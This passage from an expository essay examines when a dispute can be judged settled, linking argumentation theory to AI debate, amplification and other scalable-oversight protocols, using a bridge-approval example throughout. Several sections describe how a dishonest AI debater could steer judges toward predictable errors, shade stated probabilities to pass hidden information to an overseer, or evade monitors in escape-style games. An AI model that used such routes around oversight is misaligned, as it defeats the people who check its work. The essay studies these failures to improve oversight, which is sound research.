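| Johnson | Both of Paul's objections, and the last train home, which only she has noticed | After the phone call and an answer about the journey home, if the core of each reply is good |
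| Aikin | Whatever Paul takes to be a defeater, and objections he would be likely to meet elsewhere | When Paul can see that none of them defeats the conclusion |

Paul could still object that the clerk was probably reading from the same website. Under Johnson's criteria, whether Ruth has to answer depends on how strong that objection is, and she and Paul may disagree about this.

### Judging what is serious

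Johnson's favourite example of a neglected objection is the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's long argument that illocutionary forces do not exist. Illocutionary forces are the acts, such as promising or marrying, that people perform by speaking, and Searle's theory of language depended on them. Searle replied in a footnote that Cohen's conclusion "seems unwarranted", and later told a student that the article had not been worth answering directly. Johnson thinks the objection met every test of seriousness, so he and Searle, who both know how to assess an argument, disagree about whether this one needed a reply.

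Govier reports a study by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who interviewed 160 people about questions such as why children fail at school. Half could not state any objection to their own view.

An objection that seems weak may be a strong one stated badly. *Commentary on Johnson* (Finocchiaro, 2007) cites a witness who watched Galileo defend the Copernican theory in Rome and reported that he strengthened his opponents' arguments with new grounds before answering them. A judge who heard only the original versions might have dismissed them too soon.

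In *Responding To Objections*, Johnson (2006) calls an objection strong if it forces the arguer to change the substance of the argument, and weak if it needs only a minor repair. His example is a senator who defended the city of Windsor against a novelist who called it grimy. The senator can change a word if a critic says that the city's famous flower park consists mostly of roses, but he loses a premise if a critic shows that the schools he called fine are below standard. He has to work out his answer before he can apply this test, so he can't use it to decide which objections to skip. The 2001 paper states that it cannot deal with how to determine which criticisms are most serious.

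An overseer who misjudges which objections are serious can do as much harm as a challenger who misses a flaw. Suppose the challenger always finds the wrong step in a bridge argument, but the engineer dismisses one fatal objection in twenty as trivial and accepts the argument. Then at least 5% of flawed arguments get through, however well both sides handle the rest. A defender that learns which flaws look trivial can get even more through. For example, the engineer could easily mistake the dispute over whether an amendment covers the hangers for a quibble about wording. The challenger could be allowed to contest the dismissal, but its case would be another argument open to objections, and someone would have to decide which of those were serious.

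## Formal models of when a dispute is settled

Computer scientists who study argumentation have found exact methods for turning a set of objections and replies into a verdict. They assume that someone has already listed the arguments and recorded which ones attack which. This sets aside the problem of judging whether an objection is serious, but it lets them prove when a dispute is over and when further information could reopen it.

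### Arguments and attacks

Most formal models of when a dispute is settled build on *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), which formalises the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In one example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the other's government does not recognise hers, and he replies that hers does not recognise his either. She answers that his is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal. If the exchange stops there, her opening argument stands.

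Dung's argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It does not use the content of the arguments, so the same mathematics applies to disputes on any subject.

Part of the dispute about the bridge's hangers looks like this:

- A: The hangers are strong enough.
- B: The specification gives a lower steel strength than A assumes.
- C: A later amendment raised the steel grade for the hangers.

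A set of arguments defends an argument A if it contains an attacker for each argument that attacks A. For example, if only B attacks A, and C attacks B, then the set containing just C defends A. If an argument has no attackers, the empty set defends it.

The grounded extension is the set of arguments that a cautious reasoner accepts. To compute it for a finite list:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
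2. Accept every argument that the accepted ones defend.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

In the bridge dispute, the first round accepts C and the second accepts A. B is out because the accepted argument C attacks it. Arguments that are neither accepted nor out are undecided. Every round except the last adds at least one argument, so *n* arguments need at most *n* + 1 rounds, and a computer can finish quickly even when *n* is large.

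Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. Requiring the smallest set matters when arguments attack each other, as in "Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker" and "Nixon was not a pacifist because he was a Republican". Each argument defends itself by attacking its only attacker, but the procedure accepts neither because it has no unattacked argument to start from.

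The grounded extension is cautious enough that it can exclude a conclusion that follows however a conflict is resolved. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, gives the example of Brigt Rykkje, whose birthplace suggests that he is Dutch and whose name suggests that he is Norwegian. Either nationality would be a reason to think he likes ice skating. The grounded extension leaves his nationality undecided, and therefore also leaves undecided whether he likes skating. Rival definitions consider each resolution separately and accept that he likes skating, because both resolutions support it.

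### Winning when the challenger has no move

An overseer can test a single claim with a game. In the version Prakken describes for the grounded extension, the defender opens with an argument for the claim, and the two sides then take turns attacking each other's last argument. Two extra rules apply to the defender: it may not repeat an argument, and it may not use one that the challenger's last argument attacks. A player with no legal move loses.

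The defender therefore wins when the challenger runs out of objections, much as under the silence rule. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski has proposed a debate game for AI systems that ends similarly.

A single win proves little, however. If A has two attackers and the defender can answer only one, a challenger who raises that one loses but would have won with the other. Prakken therefore counts a claim as proved only if the defender has a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the challenger plays. The defender has such a strategy exactly when the claim belongs to the grounded extension.

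The proof works backwards from the end of the game. In a winning strategy, every line of play ends with a defender's argument that nothing attacks, and the procedure accepts all of these in its first round. They defend the defender's earlier arguments, so later rounds accept those too, back to the opening claim. Conversely, if the procedure accepts the claim in, say, round five, the defender can answer each attack with an argument accepted in an earlier round than the one attacked, until it reaches an argument that nothing attacks.

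An overseer who watches one exchange sees only one of the ways the dispute could have gone. Ho and Schlobach (2025) give an example in *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation*. The proponent says that Victor is a researcher because he teaches a graduate course. The opponent objects that he is a teaching assistant, and teaching assistants cannot be researchers. The proponent replies that Victor also teaches the undergraduate course, which makes him a lecturer, and lecturers cannot be teaching assistants. The opponent has no answer and concedes. Yet the opponent could have defended the claim that Victor is a teaching assistant just as well, so Ho and Schlobach conclude only that he is possibly a researcher.

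### Repetition and endless disputes

Without the rule against repetition, a dispute over just a few arguments could go on forever. Suppose that X attacks W, Y attacks X, Z attacks Y, and W attacks Z. The defender opens with W, the challenger plays X, the defender answers with Y, and the challenger plays Z. The defender's only reply is W again, which would restart the cycle. The rule forbids that reply, so the defender loses. This result agrees with the grounded extension, which excludes W because its defence is circular and every argument in the ring is attacked.

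Prakken notes that barring repetition doesn't change which claims the defender can prove. If the challenger could answer an argument the first time, the same answer works the second time. The rule is meant to make the game end, which it guarantees only when the list of arguments is finite.

If the list of arguments is infinite, a dispute can go on forever without repeating. Suppose each argument in an infinite series is attacked by the next. Every argument then has an attacker, so the procedure has no argument to start from and the grounded extension is empty. If the series is cut off after some number of arguments, the last one has no attacker, so the procedure accepts it and every second argument counting back from it. The opening claim is therefore accepted if the number of arguments is odd and rejected if it is even. A depth limit would give the engineer a definite verdict on such a dispute,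 but the verdict would depend only on where the limit fell.

Another game that Prakken describes tests whether a claim belongs to at least one set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together answer every attack on them. In this game, the defender may repeat its own arguments and wins if the dispute never ends. A position is therefore defensible if the defender always has another answer, but it belongs to the grounded extension only if the answers come to an end.

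To show through the game that a claim belongs to the grounded extension, someone has to follow every line of play to its end. This is possible in principle if each argument has finitely many attackers, because a winning strategy then contains finitely many moves. If an argument has infinitely many attackers, nobody can play every line, even if each one is short. Even one line can be hard to finish, because the players have to know that no further attack exists. Prakken warns that, depending on the logic behind the arguments, there may be no method guaranteed to establish this. A challenger who cannot think of an objection may therefore still have a legal move.

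### When new arguments can arrive

These games assume that all the arguments exist from the start, but in most real disputes people introduce new information as they go. Prakken (2001), in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*, asks which rules still work in that setting. Soundness requires that if the defender wins, the information introduced so far supports the claim, meaning the defender would have a winning strategy in a game using only that information. Fairness requires that if the information introduced so far comes to support the claim, the defender can win from there, provided nobody adds anything new. Soundness concerns what the participants have said, so a claim can pass this test and still be false.

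Some rules that seem sensible can give the wrong result. Suppose that, to save time, each side may answer any given argument only once. The challenger objects to the hangers because of the lower steel strength, and the defender produces the amendment. But the amendment also requires a larger safety margin than the design has. This is a new objection to the original claim, but the challenger has already used its one answer to that claim. The defender therefore wins, even though the evidence presented now counts against it.

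Players need to be able to return to earlier points outside the current line of argument, because the new information may bear on a line they have abandoned. Prakken therefore lets either side answer any earlier argument, as long as the answer changes whether the opening claim currently stands. He proves that this protocol meets both requirements, but it makes the discussion less focused because players can jump between topics.

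An overseer could instead ignore the order of the exchange and compute the grounded extension of everything said. Prakken objects that this repeats work already done in the dispute, is harder for users to follow, and leaves little reason to have rules about who may reply to what. These points are persuasive for software that teaches people to argue, but they carry less weight for an engineer who has to approve a bridge, because the computation would catch an objection that the challenger was too late to use.

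Neither method includes a rule for when to stop. Under Prakken's protocol, a player who is winning now may lose as soon as the other side introduces a new fact, and Prakken relies on some outside rule to end the dispute.

### Stable status

Odekerken, Testerink and Bex (2019), in *A method for efficient argument-based inquiry*, supplied a stopping rule for a setting where questions cost time. Their software agent gathers observations by asking questions, and combines them with a fixed set of rules to build arguments for and against a topic. They call the situation stable when no further observation could change the topic's status, at which point the agent can stop asking. (This is unrelated to the stability assumption in some AI debate protocols, which is about small changes in probabilities.)

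The Dutch police use the idea to handle reports of online trade fraud. They receive about 40,000 a year, according to Odekerken, Borg and Bex in *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry*. Suppose someone reports waiting three months for an item bought online but doesn't mention paying for it. The system asks whether they paid. If they did not, they are not a victim of fraud under the system's rules, and nothing they could add would change that. If they did, fraud is possible, and the system goes on to ask about the web shop.

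Daphne Odekerken describes the system in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023). It had 43 rules, seven topics and 30 facts it could ask about, and hundreds of people had used it daily since its launch in September 2019. A conversation ends when all seven topics are stable. Older inquiry systems tended to make every move that might affect the outcome before stopping, as Leijten explains in a 2019 thesis.

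*Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) adapts the definition to Dung's frameworks. It starts with a finite list of every argument that could ever appear, called the argumentation universe. Some arguments on the list are already present and the rest are uncertain. Each way of adding some, all or none of the uncertain arguments gives one possible future. A claim is stable if it is accepted in every possible future or in none.

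The hanger dispute shows how this works. Add two arguments to the three above:

- D: The contractor obtained a waiver that let it use the old steel grade on this bridge.
- E: The amendment forbids waivers.

D attacks C, because a valid waiver would mean the amendment does not apply. E attacks D. Nobody has searched the contractor's files, so D may or may not exist.

| Arguments present | Order of acceptance | Is A accepted? |
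|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C, then A | Yes |
| A, B, C, D | D, then B | No |
| A, B, C, E | C and E, then A | Yes |
| A, B, C, D, E | E, then C, then A | Yes |

Before anyone finds E, the first two rows are the possible futures. A is accepted now, but it is not stable, because a waiver would overturn it. A challenger who has never heard of a waiver would raise no objection, so the silence rule would accept A. Once the engineer reads the clause that forbids waivers, only the last two rows remain possible. A is stable because it is accepted in both. The engineer can stop without searching the files, even though D remains unresolved.

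### The cost of checking

Odekerken's chapter reports that deciding whether an argument is certain to stay accepted is coNP-complete for the grounded extension. This means, roughly, that a "no" has a short proof that is easy to check, while nobody knows of an equally short proof for every "yes". Computer scientists doubt that any method is fast in every case. Thirty unknown yes-or-no facts have about a billion combinations of answers, and a program that tested each one would be too slow for a live conversation.

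This asymmetry matters to an overseer. A challenger can show that a claim is not stable by describing one future in which the verdict changes, such as the one with the waiver, and the engineer then only has to compute the grounded extension for that future. A defender who says the claim is stable has to be right about every future, which the engineer may find much harder to confirm.

The police system first used an approximation. According to Mailly and Rossit, the number of steps in the 2019 algorithm grows with the square of the number of rules and possible facts, and the algorithm is always right when it reports that a topic is stable. It sometimes misses a stable topic, so the system asks the citizen some unnecessary questions but never ends the conversation too early. *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, 2022) identified conditions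 under which a later version misses no stable topics.

In *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025) replaced the approximation with exact algorithms. ASPIC+ builds arguments from rules and facts, whereas Dung's frameworks take the arguments as given. On real police data, the exact test for stability took about as long as the approximate one, fast enough to use while a citizen waits. The problem is still computationally hard in the worst case, but such cases seem rare in this application.

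The same paper also defines which missing information is worth looking for. A fact is relevant if there is some situation in which learning it would make the topic stable. The existence of the waiver is relevant to A only until the engineer finds E. Deciding relevance is harder than deciding stability, because the program has to find a suitable situation and then check that the verdict holds in every future that remains. The problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe to be harder than coNP. The exact algorithms still ran quickly on the police data, and they can list all the relevant facts at once, which shows what is still worth asking.

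Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, apply relevance to whole sets of arguments. They ask whether a given set is certain to be the grounded extension, or to meet another definition of acceptability. They prove that the answer is stable exactly when no uncertain argument or attack is relevant to it. An overseer could therefore keep resolving relevant uncertainties and stop when none are left.

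They also define a stricter condition, strong relevance, which an uncertainty meets if it has to be resolved on every route to a stable answer. In the hanger dispute, if the engineer does not yet know whether the amendment forbids waivers, finding a clause that forbids them would settle A in the defender's favour, but so would proof that no waiver exists. Both uncertainties are relevant, but neither is strongly relevant, because the engineer needs to resolve only one. Xiong and Zhang found fast tests for relevance and strong relevance under several definitions of acceptability, though not for the grounded extension.

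### The list of possible arguments

All of these results depend on a list of what might still come up. Suppose a court has struck down the clause that forbids waivers, but the engineer's list omits this possibility. The engineer would correctly compute from that list that A is stable. If the court ruling and a waiver then both turned up, the ruling would defeat E, the waiver would defeat C, and A would fall.

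Leaving room on the list for unknown objections doesn't help. If a new objection to A that nothing answers could always appear, then A is rejected in some possible future, so it can never be stable while it is accepted. The engineer needs some reason to think the list covers every objection that could succeed.

The police have some reason to assume a finite list of relevant facts, because experts on trade fraud wrote the rules and only a limited number of facts matter to them. Odekerken and colleagues consider this assumption natural in criminal investigation. They also treat the observations entered into the system as certain, so a citizen who lies about having paid can still bring the conversation to a stable but wrong conclusion.

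An overseer of a stronger system has less information to work with. The defender may have used design methods the engineer has never seen, and these can fail in ways nobody has listed. The engineer could ask the defender to list everything that might go wrong, but the stopping rule would then depend on the defender being honest and thorough. A capable challenger can add to the list, but the engineer would still have trouble telling a complete list from one that lacks only the fatal argument.

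## Stopping at a question the overseer can judge

An overseer who can't list every possible objection may still be able to settle one small question, such as what a gauge reads. Under the base case rule, the two sides narrow their dispute until only such a question remains, and the side that is right about it wins. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling all rely on questions like this, but they reach them in different ways.

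### Halving a disputed sum

Suppose the bridge deck has 1,024 concrete panels, and a table lists the weight of each. The defender says the panels weigh 5,120 tonnes in total, and the challenger says 5,123. The engineer has no time to add up the weights, so each side states the weight of the first 512 panels and the weight of the last 512. Because the two sides disagree about the total, they must disagree about at least one half. They split that half in two and repeat the process.

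| Round | Panels in dispute | Defender's halves (tonnes) | Challenger's halves (tonnes) | They continue with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 2,560 + 2,560 | 2,560 + 2,563 | The second half |
| 2 | 512 | 1,280 + 1,280 | 1,283 + 1,280 | The first half |
| 3 | 256 | 640 + 640 | 640 + 643 | The second half |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 2 | 5 + 5 | 8 + 5 | The first panel |

After ten rounds, only one panel remains. The defender says it weighs 5 tonnes, the challenger says 8, and the engineer looks up the actual weight. In each round, the engineer also checks that each side's weights for the two halves add up to the total that side gave before. The whole check takes 20 additions and one look-up, instead of 1,023 additions.

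Suppose the defender's total is false and the challenger always states true sums. Two true halves can't add up to a false total, so in every round the defender must misstate at least one half or fail the engineer's addition check. The defender can choose where to put the error but can't get rid of it, and after ten rounds it is a false claim about one panel. The same reasoning shows why an honest defender is protected from a lying challenger, so the engineer doesn't need to know which side is honest.

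The engineer sees only one path through a tree with 1,024 endings. Irving and colleagues argue that a single path is evidence about the whole tree if strong players choose it. They compare this to a game of Go between two professionals. An amateur who can only count the final score still learns something about which player is better.

The guarantee therefore assumes that each side always makes the best statement available to it. A path chosen at random would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a single wrong panel. A challenger that adds badly could follow a half that the defender had stated correctly, and the look-up would then favour the defender even though the overall total was false.

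The overseer doesn't always have to understand the final question fully. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The challenger says where the first mistake is, and the two sides narrow the dispute to one inference whose premises they both accept. A judge who doesn't know the technical terms may still see that the conclusion follows. The challenger can't attack the premises, because it has already said the first mistake was elsewhere. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this unsettling, and leave open whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

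A debate can end earlier if one side concedes, or it can reach the depth limit before it reaches a question the judge can settle. When the limit comes first, Irving and colleagues want a debater to be able to win by showing that the question is too hard to resolve in time. In a game limited to 100 moves, for example, a player could show this by avoiding defeat for all 100. The judge has to be strict about accepting such claims, because debate is useless if a debater can always win by saying the question is too hard.

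### Long computations and PSPACE

Halving also works for long computations. Suppose a program runs for 2⁵⁰ steps, about a million billion, and the two sides disagree about what its memory contains at the end. Each side states what the memory contained halfway through. They continue with the first half of the run if they disagree about that, and with the second half if they agree. After fifty rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can carry out.

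The best-known theorem about debate builds on this idea. It concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. One example is playing Go perfectly when the number of moves is limited. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a judge who needs only time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, and who reaches the right answer when the debaters play optimally. Without debaters, such a judge could solve only problems that a computer can solve quickly. If one system proposed solutions, the judge could also handle problems whose solutions are easy to check. Each further round of reply adds harder problems, up to PSPACE.

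Irving and colleagues call this result an analogy because they don't expect trained systems to play optimally on all these problems. Their halving method also fails when a computation involves chance. A dishonest debater could present a simulation of the wind on the bridge in which every gust is plausible but no strong one ever comes. A judge who checks one step would find nothing wrong with that step. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol, the two debaters therefore generate the random numbers together. As Holland and colleagues describe it, each debater contributes a number, and the random number is the part of the sum after the decimal point, so neither side controls the result.

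### Where amplification and reward modelling end

Iterated amplification splits up questions in a similar way but has no challenger. To find the weight of the deck, a person asks copies of the current model for the weights of the two halves, and the model learns from the total. An untrained model answers at random, so at first the only useful training examples come from questions the person can answer alone, such as the weight of one panel. Once the model has learned those, the person can use its answers to work out the weight of two panels, then four, and so on.

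Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A short program, rather than a person, split up the questions. The model learned from tens of thousands of examples of splitting, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether people can split up real problems.

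Recursive reward modelling starts with an agent whose results the user can judge without help. Leike and colleagues give the example of a later agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so helpers trained earlier summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. For the bridge, one helper might list the loads that the design assumes, and another might compare the steel grades with the specification. The engineer would have judged results unaided only at an earlier stage, while the first helpers were in training.

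When the user divides the evaluation among helpers, the parts have to cover everything that matters. If no helper looks at corrosion, training won't discourage designs that rust. Leike and colleagues compare the argument for the whole series of agents to mathematical induction, in which the first case is true and each case implies the next. The comparison holds only if errors don't grow from one agent to the next.

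Irving and colleagues think debate has an advantage over amplification when the useful question is hard to find. Suppose a person can compare any two holiday destinations and wants the best of 1,024. In a debate, the challenger only has to name a better destination than the defender's, while amplification needs something like a knockout tournament with ten rounds. A challenger can also find a revealing question that a person would never think of. Amplification could gain this advantage too if developers trained its question-asking model to expose mistakes.

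### How little the overseer has to read

The debaters can reduce the ten rounds about the deck to one. The defender writes down all its sums at once, for the halves, the quarters and every smaller group, and the challenger points to one that is wrong. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, called cross-examination, to work out how many bits of a debate the judge has to read.

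In their model, each step of a computation combines two bits into one. If there are *s* steps, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which step the challenger means, and three more for the step's two inputs and its claimed result. They also prove that if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. This is because a judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, has at most 2ᵏ places to look across all the values those bits could take.

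For an input of a million bits, the lower limit is about 20 bits, the same figure Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for verification. The actual number can be higher. By their formula, cross-examining a computation of a trillion steps takes 43 bits. Both numbers are small, equivalent to three to six letters of text, but an engineer might need a day to decide whether one step is right. The results also assume debaters with unlimited ability.

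Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) count human judgements instead of bits and limit the honest debater's computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. For a computation of *T* steps, the honest debater does work proportional to about *T* log *T* and is still likely to win against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

All these results depend on one honest and capable debater. Chen and colleagues remove this requirement for tasks in which a few wrong answers can't change the outcome. The defender states an answer to every question that the task would put to people, and proves that its conclusion follows from those answers. If the conclusion is false, many of the answers must be false too, so random checks will probably find one. For example, if at least a tenth of the answers must be false, 44 random checks have less than a 1% chance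 of missing them all, even if there are a million answers. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single defender can work for every task.

The defender must not be able to change its answers to suit the checks. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* by saving a copy of the defender's state once it has worked out its answers. The overseer asks about one answer, restores the saved state, and asks about another. The defender has no memory of the earlier question, so that question can't affect its reply.

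The test used an image classifier in place of the human judges. The overseer consulted it a median of about 76 times, while the largest computation would have needed 67 million answers if done directly. Checking was faster than doing the computation directly only when there were more than about seven million questions. The guarantee also fails if the model can keep notes anywhere the overseer doesn't restore.

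### When the overseer gets the small question wrong

Zhang and colleagues point out that the proofs by Chen and colleagues and the 2023 proofs by Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgements as the definition of the correct answer. The base case therefore can't be wrong in these proofs, even though a real engineer can misread the table.

The damage depends on how many of the small answers the verdict relies on. Suppose the engineer misreads one entry in a hundred at random. In the debate, the verdict depends on a single entry, so a misreading spoils it at most 1% of the time. Amplification adds up the deck from individual panels, so it uses all 1,024 entries, and the chance of reading every one correctly is about 1 in 30,000. If five people read each entry and the majority decides, that chance rises to 99%, provided they make mistakes independently.

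Debate loses this advantage if the overseer's mistakes are predictable, because a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards a question that the overseer will get wrong. A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows signs of this. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit was in an image, and a third program judged the dispute from only six pixels, which the two debaters had chosen. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw random pixels. But the successful lies involved mostly 8s and 9s, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

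The research organisation Ought (2020) tested how well people judge small questions in an experiment without AI. Each participant judged one step of a short argument about a film review, without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. When participants judged a claim with no supporting steps, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. They did better when Ought combined their judgements of one or two levels of supporting steps. Ought described its analysis as exploratory. Zhang and colleagues describe the combined verdicts as unreliable because judgements of individual steps varied widely.

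### Chains of overseers

Errors can also build up when AI systems oversee one another. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models a chain in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The chain succeeds only if every level does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each level.

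To estimate those chances, they had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to evade it. The games were Mafia (in which villagers look for a hidden killer), a debate before a judge, a search for malicious code, and a role-played escape from an AI company. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about ten games in eleven.

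More levels mean a smaller gap at each level, but also more chances to fail. To illustrate their formula, suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. Suppose also that the game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides are equally capable.

| Levels | Chance of success at each level | Chance that every level succeeds |
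|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |

Two levels are best in this example. If the game favours the system under oversight, a single level appears to be best.

Engels and colleagues estimated how often the best chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points in the four games they tested. The success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for the escape, and it generally fell as the gap widened. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. The best number of levels grew with the gap in every game except the search for malicious code, where two levels were best for a middle range of gaps and one was best for large gaps.

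The percentages are rough. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive rather than training them to. They also multiplied the chances at each level as if the levels were independent, which would give the wrong answer if one overseer passed on a blind spot to the next. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the estimates may not hold for current systems.

### Proof checkers

A mechanical checker can judge the last question in place of the overseer, and for formal proofs it also removes the need for a challenger. Lean is a program that checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it would find a single wrong step among a thousand without anyone pointing to it.

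In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is like the determinant, except that no terms are subtracted. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both proofs come with Lean versions, so an overseer who can't follow either proof can still run Lean to confirm that the formal version is correct.

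The overseer then has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), about an earlier set of AI proofs, describes this as the one step that still needs a person. Everything else depends on trusting Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, rather than the AI model.

A small change to the statement of VP ≠ VNP could make it false or trivial. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A formal statement that used those numbers would be false. If the definition of a computation left out multiplication by mistake, the theorem would be true but trivial, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it.

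A precise statement can also be narrower than people expect. OpenAI has published a proof, with a Lean version, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, it shows that a smooth fluid starting at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. This settles statement C in the official description of the prize problem. Statement C allows an outside force, which a fluid at rest needs to start moving, so the proof doesn't answer whether a fluid can develop a singularity without one.

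Reading a formal statement usually takes much less time than reading its proof, but the statement may depend on long definitions that only a specialist can judge. For the bridge, Lean could confirm that the hangers bear the load given in the formal statement, but the engineer would still have to decide whether that load is high enough for the worst storm the bridge will face.

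## Stopping when no objection remains

The engineer has no table that lists the worst storm the bridge will face. Under the silence rule, the engineer instead accepts the defender's figure once no challenger has an objection left. The engineer no longer has to judge the storm directly, but must judge how strongly the challenger's silence supports the figure.

### What a judge may infer from silence

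Barnes and colleagues wrote their rules while people argued over physics puzzles in front of judges who knew less physics. When a debate ends because nobody contests an objection, the judge is instructed to assume that any conceded objection would probably have held up in debate and that the remaining claims have no obvious flaws.

In the same document, the team wrote that it was "pretty sure" these instructions were wrong. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning when its opponent raises a weak objection. If the debater contests the objection, that contest decides the whole debate, and the debater would win it 85% of the time. If conceding leaves it with an 88% chance, it does better to concede, even though the objection is probably false. The judge's inferences should depend on when debaters object and concede, which depends in turn on what they expect the judge to infer.

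In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Abram Demski asked what instructions to judges would work. Paul Christiano suggested that what a judge infers from silence should depend on how many rounds are left. If nobody contests a statement with eleven rounds to go, the judge assumes that its author could have defended it for ten more. Christiano added that even after training, the judge knows only that neither side expects to gain much by continuing. With no rounds left, silence is no evidence for a statement, because a debater can say anything in the last round without risking a reply. Demski proposed ending debates at random so that nobody knows which round is the last. Christiano preferred to keep the limit and have judges distrust late statements that aren't self-evident.

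Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) changed how debaters choose the next point to discuss. Under an earlier version of the rules, a random draw decided which debater chose, and a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question until time ran out. Under the new rule, a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose. If both are willing to do this, a random draw picks one of them, and if neither is, the debate ends.

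The penalty for each extra round stops the looping, but it also means that a challenger may stay silent after finding a real flaw. Suppose winning is worth 100 points and another round carries a 5-point penalty. A challenger that sees only a 4% chance of convincing the judge will not object, because its expected gain of 4 points is smaller than the penalty.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about a debate that the challenger can stop at any step. It covers tasks that people could do by following written instructions, even if some steps call for judgement. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and people will disagree about some of them. The protocol therefore treats a judgement as a probability:

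1. The defender carries out the next step and states how likely people are to answer yes. It might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study.
2. The two sides generate a random number together, which turns that probability into a yes or a no.
3. The challenger lets the step stand or aborts the debate.
4. After an abort, the overseer puts that one question to many people. The defender wins if the share who answer yes is close enough to 75%, and otherwise loses.
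5. If the challenger never aborts, the answer produced by the last step stands.

The theorem assumes that the instructions give the right answer more than two-thirds of the time when people actually follow them. An honest defender of a true claim then wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the challenger does. If the challenger is honest, a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5, whatever the defender does. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 independent debates reduces either kind of error to roughly 1%.

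The other condition limits how sensitive the result is to small changes in human judgement. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *K* points. The number of human judgements that the overseer needs grows with *K*² and can be very large. With *K* equal to 1, the formula in the proof asks for about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because the overseer has to detect an error of a fraction of a percentage point. (A version of the proof in Lean uses different constants.)

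The bridge argument fits this condition badly because all 1,000 steps have to pass. If the chance that people approve each correct step falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that they approve all 1,000 falls to 37%. A drop of 0.1 percentage points per step becomes a drop of 63 points for the whole argument, so *K* is above 600. For arguments of this form, *K* grows in proportion to the argument's length, but the theorem guarantees less checking only when *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the length. If the engineer gives the same correct answer every time, a simpler theorem applies. The challenger names one step, the engineer checks it, and the honest side always wins.

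In training, people settle the question when the challenger aborts, but in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the silence rule with no human judge. The protection then depends entirely on the challenger being able to predict human judgements accurately at every step and still behaving as it did in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may assume AI systems are more accurate than they are, and leave open whether less accurate prediction would be enough.

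Holland and colleagues show that a defender can also use the margin of error the overseer allows, by shading each stated probability by an amount too small for an objection to succeed. Over many rounds, these small biases can convey a good deal of information about an unrelated question, even though the verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues propose that the challenger also check for biases that persist over a run of rounds. Without this check, a lack of objections to the verdict is no evidence that the defender presented its case neutrally.

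### The premises behind the rule

The case for accepting a claim after silence needs four premises:

1. If the argument is flawed, some objection would show this to the overseer.
2. The challenger can find that objection.
3. The challenger will raise it.
4. The overseer will uphold it, and will reject false objections.

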